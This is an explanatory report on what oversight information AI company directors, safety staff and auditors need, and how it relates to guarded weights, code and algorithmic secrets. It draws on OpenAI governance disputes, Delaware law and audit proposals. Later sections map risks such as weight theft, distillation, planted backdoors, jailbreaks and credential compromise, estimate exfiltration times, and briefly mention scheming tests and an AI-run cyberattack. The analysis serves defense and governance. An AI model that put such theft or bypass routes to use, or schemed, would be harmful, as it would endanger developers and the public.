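# What AI company boards and safety staff need to see: oversight information and protected model assets

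## The assets, the overseers and the argument for keeping them apart

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to protect their models, and the methods behind them, from theft. They also have to let people check that the models are safe to build and release. These overseers, who include directors, staff safety researchers, auditors and outside assessors, may ask to see the same models and methods the company is protecting. One proposal for resolving this conflict is to give overseers good records about the models but no access to the models themselves.

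Most companies have committed in writing to both model security and oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Eleven include measures to protect a model from theft, and all twelve include some form of internal or external oversight. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the paper covers.

### What the companies guard

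Model weights are the numbers, stored in very large matrices, that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model with a modest amount of additional code. Weights are mostly kept in data centers, though Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting those centers, noted that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A rival who steals weights gets something very expensive for free. Thiergart is more concerned that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

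Code here means the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it. Some of it contains algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as a cheaper way to do a training run or a recipe for teaching a model to reason. Thiergart considers these much harder to protect than weights, because a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A person can memorize that much. A rival can use a stolen secret to speed up its own research, and a saboteur can use it to choose better targets.

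Weights, code and algorithmic secrets are sensitive assets, meaning things whose disclosure would let others copy, rebuild, alter or misuse a model. The other category, metadata, consists of records about a model or its development that do not reproduce it, such as evaluation results, the amount of computing power used in a training run, the date staff began using a model internally, or an incident log. For example, if a model solves 62 out of 100 hacking exercises, that result may matter a great deal to a director, but it gives a competitor almost no help in building the model. Metadata can also include arguments. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

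### Four kinds of access

People who assess models describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an assessor sees only the model's outputs. The assessor might send it five hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals. Grey-box access adds some of the internal workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which can show that it nearly complied with a request it refused. White-box access covers all of the internal workings, including the weights, so an assessor can experiment on the model, for example by training it briefly on dangerous tasks to find out whether it was already able to do what it had refused to do.

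Outside-the-box information consists of documents, data and code about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. For example, an assessor might learn from the test records that the model had one attempt at each exercise, whereas a real attacker would have made hundreds.

White-box access does not require possession of the weights. A researcher can run experiments on them on the company's own servers without holding a copy, and the risk of theft is very different from when a researcher leaves the building with the file on a drive. Outside-the-box information is also not the same as metadata. A table of test scores is both, but training code is outside-the-box information and a sensitive asset, and the proposal to share only records would withhold it.

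### The overseers and their powers

Directors have the most formal power, since a board can dismiss the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and that within days he was back and the board was being replaced. The directors' complaint was about information. The episode also suggests that the power to dismiss may be weaker in practice than it looks in the bylaws.

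A full board seldom has time for the details of a model release, so it can delegate them to a committee. OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) gives the committee oversight of major model releases. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, sits below the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), this group recommends the safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections.

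It is not entirely clear whether the committee can block a release, because to "oversee" a decision could mean holding a veto over it or only hearing about it afterwards. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news item that appears to relay TechCrunch, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, its flagship of September 2026. OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, uses softer wording. It requires a safety review at each stage of a model's life and again has the committee "oversee" the outcome. The rules are also changing, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August.

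Directors differ in how well they can assess the information they receive. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop a central method for training language models on human feedback, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he offers the committee his expertise in what he calls a critical moment. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that he also sits on the board of the company's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, which gives him access to information. A director with his background can find flaws in an evaluation report, but one whose career was in finance or the army will probably have to rely on someone else's reading of it.

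Anthropic has a different governance structure. In October 2024, Caputo described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members had no financial interest in the company and whose power was to grow until the trust could determine the company's course. That account concerns the trust's authority over the company as a whole, not a right to stop a particular model.

Internal safety researchers do the testing that everyone above them relies on. OpenAI has about 200 of them, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, working in separate teams on evaluations and guardrails, the Preparedness Framework, alignment (training models to act on human values) and investigations. Their main formal power is to report upward. In 2024, Caputo writes, OpenAI's Preparedness Team could send an urgent report to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group if it found a dangerous capability, but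 the group could decide that the problem was not real and recommend doing nothing. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, so the directors depended on his appointees for the information they needed to keep him in check.

Internal auditors are meant to give a board a second source of information about the company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define internal audit as independent assurance about a company's governance, risk management and controls, reported directly to the board. The board approves the audit plan, and the auditors report their findings. They do not run the company or decide on releases. Gomez and colleagues sort what auditors might see into structural information (organization charts, safety policies), procedural information (internal reports, the design of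 controls), operational information (staff interviews, incident records) and technical information (evaluations, logs, codebases). Most of this is metadata, but codebases are not. Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of organization-wide assurance at AI companies.

Outside assessors are the last group. Developers commission METR to test for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research to test for scheming and deception, and the security firm Irregular to test for skill at cyberattacks. An embedded evaluator is an assessor who works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. Both kinds of assessor see what the company agrees to show them, and the company uses their results as evidence when it makes its decision. OpenAI, for example, lists third-party evaluations among the evidence it weighs when judging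 whether a model has reached a new level of risk.

A safety researcher has to find out what a model can do. The company's directors must then decide how to respond, usually from a summary of the researcher's work.

### Compartmentalization

Companies guard their assets from their own staff as well as from outsiders. One way is compartmentalization, which restricts each project's information to the staff who need it for their work. Intelligence services have long done this because a spy or a careless employee can give away only what they know. This reasoning applies especially well to algorithmic secrets. Employees can memorize them, and no search of bags or laptops will detect that, so the surest protection is for fewer people to learn them.

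In 2025 the Financial Times described a policy of "information tenting" at OpenAI. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dates the policy to the summer of 2024, when the company was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, under the codename Strawberry. Only employees with clearance for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the rules told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its* adds that, to keep weights from leaking, internal systems stayed offline unless they had explicit approval to connect. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tenting policy walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

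OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* cites a person close to OpenAI's security team who linked the tightening to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI accused it of building by improper copying. OpenAI told reporters that it was not responding to any specific incident. The DeepSeek episode would not explain the tents well, because OpenAI's accusation was of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Distillation requires only black-box access, which any customer has, so restricting what colleagues can share with each other does not prevent it. The tents make better sense as a defense against insiders and against the foreign espionage that US officials had been warning about.

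These reports concern employees in general, and there is no public record of how the tents affected safety staff in particular. The rule would imply, though, that a safety researcher without clearance for Strawberry could not have read the project's documents or questioned its engineers, and might not have known there was anything to worry about. A cleared researcher could have seen a great deal, but could not have taken a worry to an uncleared colleague for a second opinion.

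Thiergart wants much stronger security than companies now have, but thinks that compartmentalization as extreme as that of US government programs would reduce productivity too much. Companies therefore have some reason to look for a middle course between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and sharing metadata is the obvious candidate. Someone outside a project could receive its test results and incident reports without learning how the model works.

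### The separation argument

The separation argument generalizes that middle course to everyone who oversees the company. It has four premises:

1. Overseers need only the information that could change their decisions.
2. Metadata contains all of that information.
3. The company can share metadata without exposing its sensitive assets.
4. Overseers can rely on the metadata they receive.

If all four hold, overseers can do their work from metadata alone, and the company can keep the assets closed to them.

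The first premise is that an overseer needs only decision-relevant information about the model. An overseer has a limited set of actions to choose from, such as approving a release, delaying it, demanding more tests or alerting the board, and information is decision-relevant if it could change which of these the overseer takes. The second premise is that every fact that could change a decision is stated in a record, or in one the company could make. The third concerns leakage, and it would fail if a rival could work out the methods from the records. The fourth concerns trust, because somebody inside the company wrote the record, and an overseer who sees only the record cannot compare it with the model.

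The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But "overseers" covers people with quite different jobs, and a premise that is true of a director could be false of a safety researcher. One should therefore assess the argument separately for each job.

The argument for keeping overseers away from model assets is mainly about theft, and it is a serious one. If a board approves a model it should have stopped, the company can often withdraw the model and limit the damage, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The thief can also remove the safety training, so a leak through an overseer would undo the safeguards that overseer had insisted on.

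Model assets would also be harder to protect if overseers held copies. OpenAI guards unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. Those controls would be difficult to extend to a copy held by a director who spends most of the week at another institution, or by an assessor who works for several developers. Even people in good standing within a company can take its secrets. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

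AI companies have little security to spare. Security specialists grade them on a scale from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which would stop a state that had made the company a priority target. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Her estimate is well over a year old and rests on her own dealings with the companies, but if it was even roughly right, they could not then have withstood a determined state, whether or not more people had access to the model assets.

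Directors seem to lose little by comparison if they can't access the model weights. The weights are an enormous quantity of numbers, and looking at them would not help a director decide whether to approve the release. Even Gomez and colleagues, who expect auditors with technical access to provide better assurance, accept that such access raises the security risk. They suggest that when a company brings in outside specialists to help with an audit, it can reserve the most sensitive material for its internal auditors, or for the chief audit executive alone.

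## Which facts change an overseer's decision

According to the separation argument, overseers need only the information that could change their decisions. Whether that is true depends on what it takes for a fact to change a decision.

### A counterfactual test

Suppose a director intends to approve a release but could first ask whether the evaluators tested the model with its safeguards off. Some answers would lead her to delay. The question is decision-relevant if at least one answer that she cannot already rule out would change what she does. Formally, a(x) ≠ a₀ for at least one such answer x, where a₀ is what she would do without asking and a(x) is what she would do after hearing x.

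An overseer has to apply this test before knowing the answer. If the evaluators did test without safeguards and found nothing alarming, the director approves the release, as she would have anyway, but she was still right to ask. So a company can't show that a report is useless by pointing out that it has never changed the board's mind.

Which facts are relevant also depends on the overseer's powers. A committee that can block a release can act on test results it receives the week before, while one that hears about releases afterwards can use the same results only to ask for a withdrawal or to complain. A company could therefore shorten the list of relevant facts by weakening its overseers, and then truthfully say that they didn't need to know the rest.

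Some facts change a decision only in combination. A director who learns only that a model got a middling score on hacking exercises might still approve it. She might also approve it if she learns only that the safeguards were on during the test. If she learns both, she may realize that the score understates what the model can do, and stop the release. Checking facts one at a time, and discarding each one that would change nothing by itself, would miss such combinations.

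Asking for more information is an action, but it should count under this test only if one of the possible answers could change something outside the inquiry, such as a release date, a safeguard, a budget or somebody's job. Otherwise almost every fact would count as relevant, because it could prompt another question.

Much information is interesting but wouldn't change an overseer's decision. A director might want to know how the company taught its model to reason, but if the test results and safeguards would be the same whatever the method, the answer won't affect her vote. A company may also be legally required to give a regulator a document that no director would act on.

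It is harder to say whether information for checking another fact would change a decision. The transcripts behind a test score could change a director's decision if she doubts the score and they reveal an error, but they are of no use to her if she trusts it. The fourth premise concerns whether overseers can trust the records they receive, so the report assumes for now that the records are accurate.

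If "need" means "need in order to decide", the first premise is close to true by definition, but applying it requires knowing the questions in advance. The premise is a good guide to what a board should receive, because a board makes a small number of recurring decisions and its directors can write down most of what they will want to know. It is a poor guide to what a safety researcher should receive, because she often doesn't know what she is looking for until the model does something odd.

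### Matching decisions to facts

The main decisions, with the facts most likely to change them, are roughly these:

| Decision | Who takes it | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Board or its committee | Results on dangerous tasks; unresolved objections from safety staff; the planned date |
| Allow internal use | Board or its committee | Who will use the model; which company systems it can reach; which tests are still unfinished |
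| Pause training | Board | A result close to a limit in the company's policy; an incident during training; the size of the next planned run |
| Spend more on security | Board | What the model can do without safeguards; attempted break-ins; the gap between present and target security |
| Replace an executive | Board | Conflicts between the executive's statements and other evidence; undisclosed financial interests |
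| Choose which tests to run | Safety staff | The model's training tasks and tools; odd behavior in earlier tests |
| Require a safeguard | Safety staff | How often existing safeguards fail under attack; who will have access |
| Escalate a concern | Safety staff | A result over a limit; a skipped review; management's response to an earlier warning |

A director can learn everything in the board's rows from a document or a conversation. The rows for safety staff include facts that someone must first produce by testing the model. For example, the rate at which a safeguard fails under attack can be shared as metadata once it has been measured, but the person measuring it needs access to the model.

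How much a fact matters can depend on the decision. If safeguards work well, what the model could do without them matters less to a decision about public release, but it still matters a great deal to the security budget because a thief can remove the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of a risk register in which theft of the weights by a state scores 15, the same as catastrophic misuse of the model's hacking skills, while unauthorized use by staff scores 8. Those scores would help a board decide how to divide its money. A careful director might also notice that three of the five risks have no date of last assessment.

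Safety staff partly determine what the board decides on by choosing which cases to escalate. At OpenAI in 2024, the Safety Advisory Group made that choice. Caputo would make the group more independent by having the board ratify its members, protecting them from dismissal, and paying for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. A simpler addition would be to send any result over a set limit straight to the board, whether or not the group would have escalated it.

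A very small fact can change an overseer's decision. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes a sworn deposition, made public in May 2026, in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, recounted a conversation about whether a new model had to go before an internal safety board. Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". One line from the lawyers would have settled the matter, and access to the model's weights would not have helped.

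### Four kinds of record

**Evaluation results** come closest to showing what a board wants to know about a model, which is what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the model that solves 62 of 100 hacking exercises refused 30 of the others and tried but failed at 8. It solved 62 of the 70 it attempted, or 89 percent. If it could have solved the refused exercises at the same rate, its ability is closer to 89 percent than to 62. A director thinking about ordinary customers may want the lower figure, since customers will meet the refusals too, but she should use the higher one when setting the security budget.

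A score is therefore of little use without the test conditions. The director needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested and whether the company trained it further afterwards. She also needs to know what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, whether the safeguards were on, and what score would have led to a different decision. Even then, a score shows only what the evaluators got the model to do, which may be less than what it can do. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors check, among other things, whether the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability.

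Results also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to lose their value faster than findings about the company's systems or governance, because attackers keep inventing new ways around safeguards. As an example, they cite Anthropic's August 2025 report of cyberattacks in which people using its model still directed operations closely. By November, Anthropic was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. A director who relied in November on an August assessment of that threat would have been badly wrong, though the assessment may have been correct in August.

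**Compute use** gives a director a rough idea of the scale of what the company is building before there is a model to test. If a planned run is several times larger than the last one, she has reason to ask for more tests along the way. But compute is only a proxy for ability. A better method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and a large run can fail. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold each year, so routine runs will soon exceed a fixed limit that only exceptional runs exceed today. To interpret a compute figure, a director needs to know what it covers (one run, or all the experiments around it), what the plan was, and how it compares with earlier models.

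An overseer can also use compute records to check whether management is keeping its promises. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for keeping highly intelligent AI under human control, left in May 2024 after concluding that management would not give his team the resources it had promised (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If some of those resources were compute, a monthly table of compute by team would have let a director see the shortfall without understanding the team's research.

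Incident logs record what has gone wrong in practice, including problems that no evaluator thought to test for. A board can use them to decide whether a safeguard is working or whether to withdraw a model. But logs omit incidents that nobody noticed, so a low count may mean a safe model or poor monitoring, and the count can rise even when actual incidents fall. For example, if a company monitors 10 percent of sessions and finds 3 incidents in one quarter, then monitors 60 percent and finds 12 in the next, the logged count quadruples. If the monitored sessions are typical and total use is steady, however, the actual number of incidents fell from about 30 to about 20.

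Directors should see the incident count together with the share of use that the company monitors, the model version, the safeguards in force and the rule for what gets logged. They should also ask how long the company keeps the underlying material. In a hypothetical audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted the conversations around its incidents on its usual schedule before anyone could investigate the causes, so its board would know about the incidents but have no way to find out why they happened.

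A board that doesn't have **deployment dates** can miss the chance to use the other three facts. The dates worth recording include when staff first use a model, when outside testers get it, and when customers do. Comparing these with the test dates shows whether anyone was using the model before the company had checked it. The early dates matter because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, outside assurance mostly does not cover the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

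The director cannot tell from the date alone whether the deployment is safe. She also needs to know who will have access to the model, what it will be able to reach, and which safeguards will be on. Above all, she needs the date early enough to postpone the launch. Learning it afterward can still help her judge management.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when the company released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In May 2024 she told the TED AI Show, a podcast, that nobody had informed the board beforehand: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she gave this as one of several examples of the chief executive making it hard for directors to do their job.

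On her account, the board lacked metadata. It needed to know that there was a product, when the company meant to release it, and what tests staff had done. A short email would have been enough. Access to the weights would not have helped, because the directors could have run a complete copy of the model every evening that November without learning that the company was about to open it to the public.

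It is less obvious that the launch passes the counterfactual test. Toner does not claim in the interview that the board would have stopped it. The release was modest, and OpenAI described the chatbot as a model that "interacts in a conversational way" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman's announcement, reproduced on software developer Willison's blog, called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release". Someone at OpenAI could honestly have thought the launch too minor to tell the board about.

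The ChatGPT launch was decision-relevant, even if the board would have let it go ahead anyway, because the answers to directors' questions could have changed the decision. Had the directors known of the plan, they could have asked whether staff had finished the safety checks, and a "no" would have been grounds for delay. Willison also recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all. If the choice was that close inside the company, a few questions from directors might have changed it.

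The ChatGPT case also shows why management should not decide what is relevant to the board. The people who would have had to judge ChatGPT important enough to report thought of it as a demo. A rule requiring management to tell the board about every public release a set number of days ahead would have applied to ChatGPT, because such a rule does not depend on anyone's forecast of a product's popularity.

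Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". This supports Toner on the lack of communication, but it doesn't show whether the directors complained before or after the launch. If they complained before, at least one of them must have heard something about it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Toner may not be neutral either, because she lost her board seat in the dispute over Altman.

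On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed the board about strategy and discussed discouraging others from releasing "similarly-powerful models". The email came out in the lawsuit, and Willison quotes it. The board therefore had its chief executive's thoughts on competition in October but, if Toner is right, still had no launch date in November.

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by 2024, replied for the company that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He said the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the events for a board committee and concluded that the previous directors did not remove Altman out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He added that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. According to The Decoder, Taylor and fellow director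 Larry Summers also said that the review drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and that Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had removed Altman, took part. Toner objects that OpenAI has not published the full results.

None of this contradicts what Toner said about ChatGPT. The review covered why the directors fired Altman, not whether anyone had told them about a product a year earlier. The reply would count against a claim that fear of a dangerous model drove the firing, but Toner herself says it did not, as Hetzner notes. The employees' support, however large, is not evidence of what the board knew in November 2022. The company has therefore not specifically answered the claim about the launch, which rests mainly on the word of two former directors who had fallen out with the company or had ties to its opponent.

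### Facts about the people in charge

The directors needed different facts to decide whether to remove Altman. By Toner's account, all four who voted to remove him had come to think they could not believe what he told them, and he was their main source of information about the company. In October 2023 two executives brought the board their own complaints, supported by screenshots and documents. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who played a major part in the removal, later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception and poor management. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony and Altman's. Asked about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was not aware of them or asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony.

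A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle who was candid with the board.

These events do show a gap in the second premise, that metadata contains everything an overseer needs. Toner says Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. That fact bore directly on whether the board was independent of him, but it is not information about any model. Much of what the two executives had to say was not recorded anywhere until they felt able to say it.

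Read strictly, the premise is false even for directors. This weakens the separation argument only slightly, because access to the weights or the code would not have revealed the missing facts either. The argument can be broadened to include sharing financial interests and correspondence, and giving staff a private way to reach the board. Khaleej Times reports that Murati had found Altman deceptive at times but wanted him to stay, and that she pressed the board for a fuller justification of its decision. Her case suggests that evidence strong enough to convince four directors may also have to convince the company's employees.

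### What Delaware law entitles directors to

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware gives directors strong rights to information. Under section 220 of its General Corporation Law, a director may examine the company's "books and records" for any purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. A court can attach conditions to the inspection.

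Evaluation reports, incident logs and compute budgets all seem to be records in this sense. Weights are more doubtful. A record is normally an account of the company's affairs, and weights are closer to the product itself, though one could argue that they are a file on the company's servers like any other. A director of a drug company can demand the trial results for a new drug, but it would be strange to call a sample of the drug a book or record. Code is somewhere in between, since the scripts for an evaluation document how the staff ran it.

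The proper-purpose requirement probably matters more than the definition. A director who wants the weights has to explain how she would use them as a director, and a test result would be more useful for nearly every board decision. She has a stronger case for seeing the evaluation code if she has reason to think someone rigged a test. Even then, a court could limit her to sending an expert to read it on the company's premises. This is a reading of the statute that appears to be untested in court.

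Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case of 1996. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore the reports. The standard is hard for a plaintiff to meet, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no committee for food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it.

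The duty is therefore to have a working system of reports on the dangers that matter most to the business. The Blue Bell directors failed because they had no regular way to hear about contamination, and nobody expected them to test the ice cream themselves. By analogy, the directors of an AI company need regular reports about dangerous capabilities and incidents, but they do not need to run the evaluations. Section 141 of the same law supports this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts.

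Neither the right of inspection nor the duty seems to give directors a general claim to weights or code, but both already support a broad claim to metadata. As the ChatGPT case illustrates, directors won't ask for the file on a product they have never heard of, so a company needs reporting rules as well as a right to inspect.

### What internal auditors should see

Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to all the information their work requires. Gomez and colleagues start from that expectation and conclude that how much access an AI company could safely grant depends on what the auditor is auditing.

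In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information. She needs charters, board minutes, policies and interviews. She might look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety objections, or compare past releases with the limits in the company's own policy. In a systems audit, she checks whether controls such as monitoring, access restrictions and incident response work in practice, so she also needs logs and technical settings. In a model audit, she checks whether the evaluations reflect what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attacks, which requires the most sensitive technical material. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, an audit of the evaluations for hacking ability takes 100 days and draws on the test methods, performance data and interviews with the evaluators.

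Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, which rests on sufficient evidence, from limited assurance, which rests on less. Gomez and colleagues think that without technical access an auditor can give no real assurance about a model and only weak assurance about the systems around it. The auditor should then state this in her report so that directors know how much to rely on it.

Documents alone can sometimes support a useful opinion. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. METR made recommendations from the documentation, without working on the model. Its opinion was about whether the method was sound, which is a narrower question than whether the model was safe. But a director who sees only policies can be wrongly reassured. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency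 Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known software flaws unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues would divide the auditors into two tiers to limit the risk of theft. Generalists would read governance documents on the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would work with weights, attack logs and test results in a closed environment from which they could not export anything. They would also confirm that the model the company released is the one it tested. They could do this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets of weights. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. This check matters a great deal to a board, which needs to know only whether the fingerprints match.

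The proposal is a design based on auditing standards and the experience of other industries, so its value at an AI company is still debatable. One concern is that even a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks, could take up half the time between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at about 110 days on average.

For directors, though, it seems sensible to read the findings and have someone who reports to them examine the evidence. But findings can be sensitive too. Gomez and colleagues put evaluation results in the same category as model weights, the most sensitive of their four, because they think a leak of either could do catastrophic harm.

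## What makes an asset sensitive, and how reports can reveal it

The third premise of the separation argument is that a company can share metadata without exposing its sensitive assets. Testing this premise requires clarifying what makes an asset sensitive, then examining what a thief or rival could learn from the records alone.

### What a holder could do

An item is sensitive if it would let someone who obtained it do at least one of five things they could not otherwise do: run a copy of the model, rebuild its capability in another model, alter the model, defeat its safeguards, or cause harm directly. Weights let someone run a copy, and a training recipe lets them rebuild the capability. A password for changing the weights on the company's servers lets them alter the model, and a list of prompts that get past the model's refusals lets them defeat its safeguards. Other material can cause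 harm without any use of the model. For example, if a model finds a flaw in widely used software during a test and writes a working program to exploit it, the transcript would help a criminal attack that software.

An asset is sensitive only if it lets someone do something they could not do before. A method that a rival has already published is therefore not sensitive, however carefully the company guards it, and most secrets lose value as others catch up. Sensitivity also depends on who holds the asset. A training recipe is worth a great deal to a company with a large data center but almost nothing to a lone criminal, who can't afford the training run and would find the list of prompts more useful.

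Weights are probably the worst thing to lose, but they are easier to guard than code or algorithmic secrets because the file is so large. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that companies typically store each weight of a large production model in 4 or 8 bits. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights would therefore take up between 500 gigabytes and a terabyte. If the company let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, copying the one-terabyte file would take 100 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed in the logs throughout.

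Code is much smaller. The programs that train a model might fit on a memory stick, so limiting the volume of data would not stop a thief, though a log of who opened which files might. Algorithmic secrets are smaller still. Thiergart worries about the couple of lines that a researcher can pass on over dinner without any log recording it.

Stolen weights cost less to use than stolen code or a stolen method, because the thief needs only enough hardware to run them. A thief with the code or the method still has to pay for data, engineers and a training run. But the weights are a single model, which newer ones will overtake, while a good method also improves the thief's later models.

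The difference in size between model weights and algorithmic secrets also affects what a company can safely show an overseer. She can use the weights without receiving a copy, but an algorithmic secret is small enough to remember, so she keeps it once she understands it.

### A map of the risks

The most detailed public attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of harm is by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They distinguish seven categories of security risk:

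- model theft, in which someone acquires a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, in which someone changes the model itself, for example by planting a hidden backdoor;
- jailbreak or safety bypass, in which someone gets around the safeguards of an unchanged model;
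- accidental exposure, in which someone reveals sensitive material by mistake;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains an evaluator's login;
- access persistence, in which a login still works after the evaluation is over and an attacker exploits it.

They add weaponization, the use of a model's capabilities for real-world harm, as an outcome that the others can lead to. Theft, reconstruction, manipulation, jailbreak and weaponization correspond closely to the five abilities in the definition above. Accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence describe how an item gets out, not what someone could do with it afterwards.

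Hurel and colleagues then set these risks against the kinds of access that an outside evaluator might have, in what they call an Access–Risk Matrix. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps, and a low one that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are their ratings for six kinds of access, with a dash where they consider the risk not applicable:

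| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponization | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, through queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
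| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Read-only access to a model's internals gets a high rating for theft because an evaluator, or someone who has broken into the evaluator's account, might steal the weights. The rating would presumably fall in an environment that blocks exports, which is one of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend. They consider the power to change the internals the riskiest kind of access, since anyone who has it can tamper with the model's behavior directly. Training data gets a high rating for reconstruction because the methods and data pipelines are in effect instructions for rebuilding the model.

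For the third premise, the row on evaluation data and results matters most, because a board's report would consist largely of such results. None of its ratings for the five harms is high, and Hurel and colleagues place it, along with queries, among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk. But an attacker can still learn from the results where the known weaknesses are, and a rival can learn what the company's models can do and where its research is heading. Gomez and colleagues put evaluation results in the same category as the weights, but they consider how bad a leak could be, whereas Hurel and colleagues consider how much the access contributes to each attack. Evaluation results also range from a single percentage to a complete record of a successful cyberattack, so no single rating suits them all.

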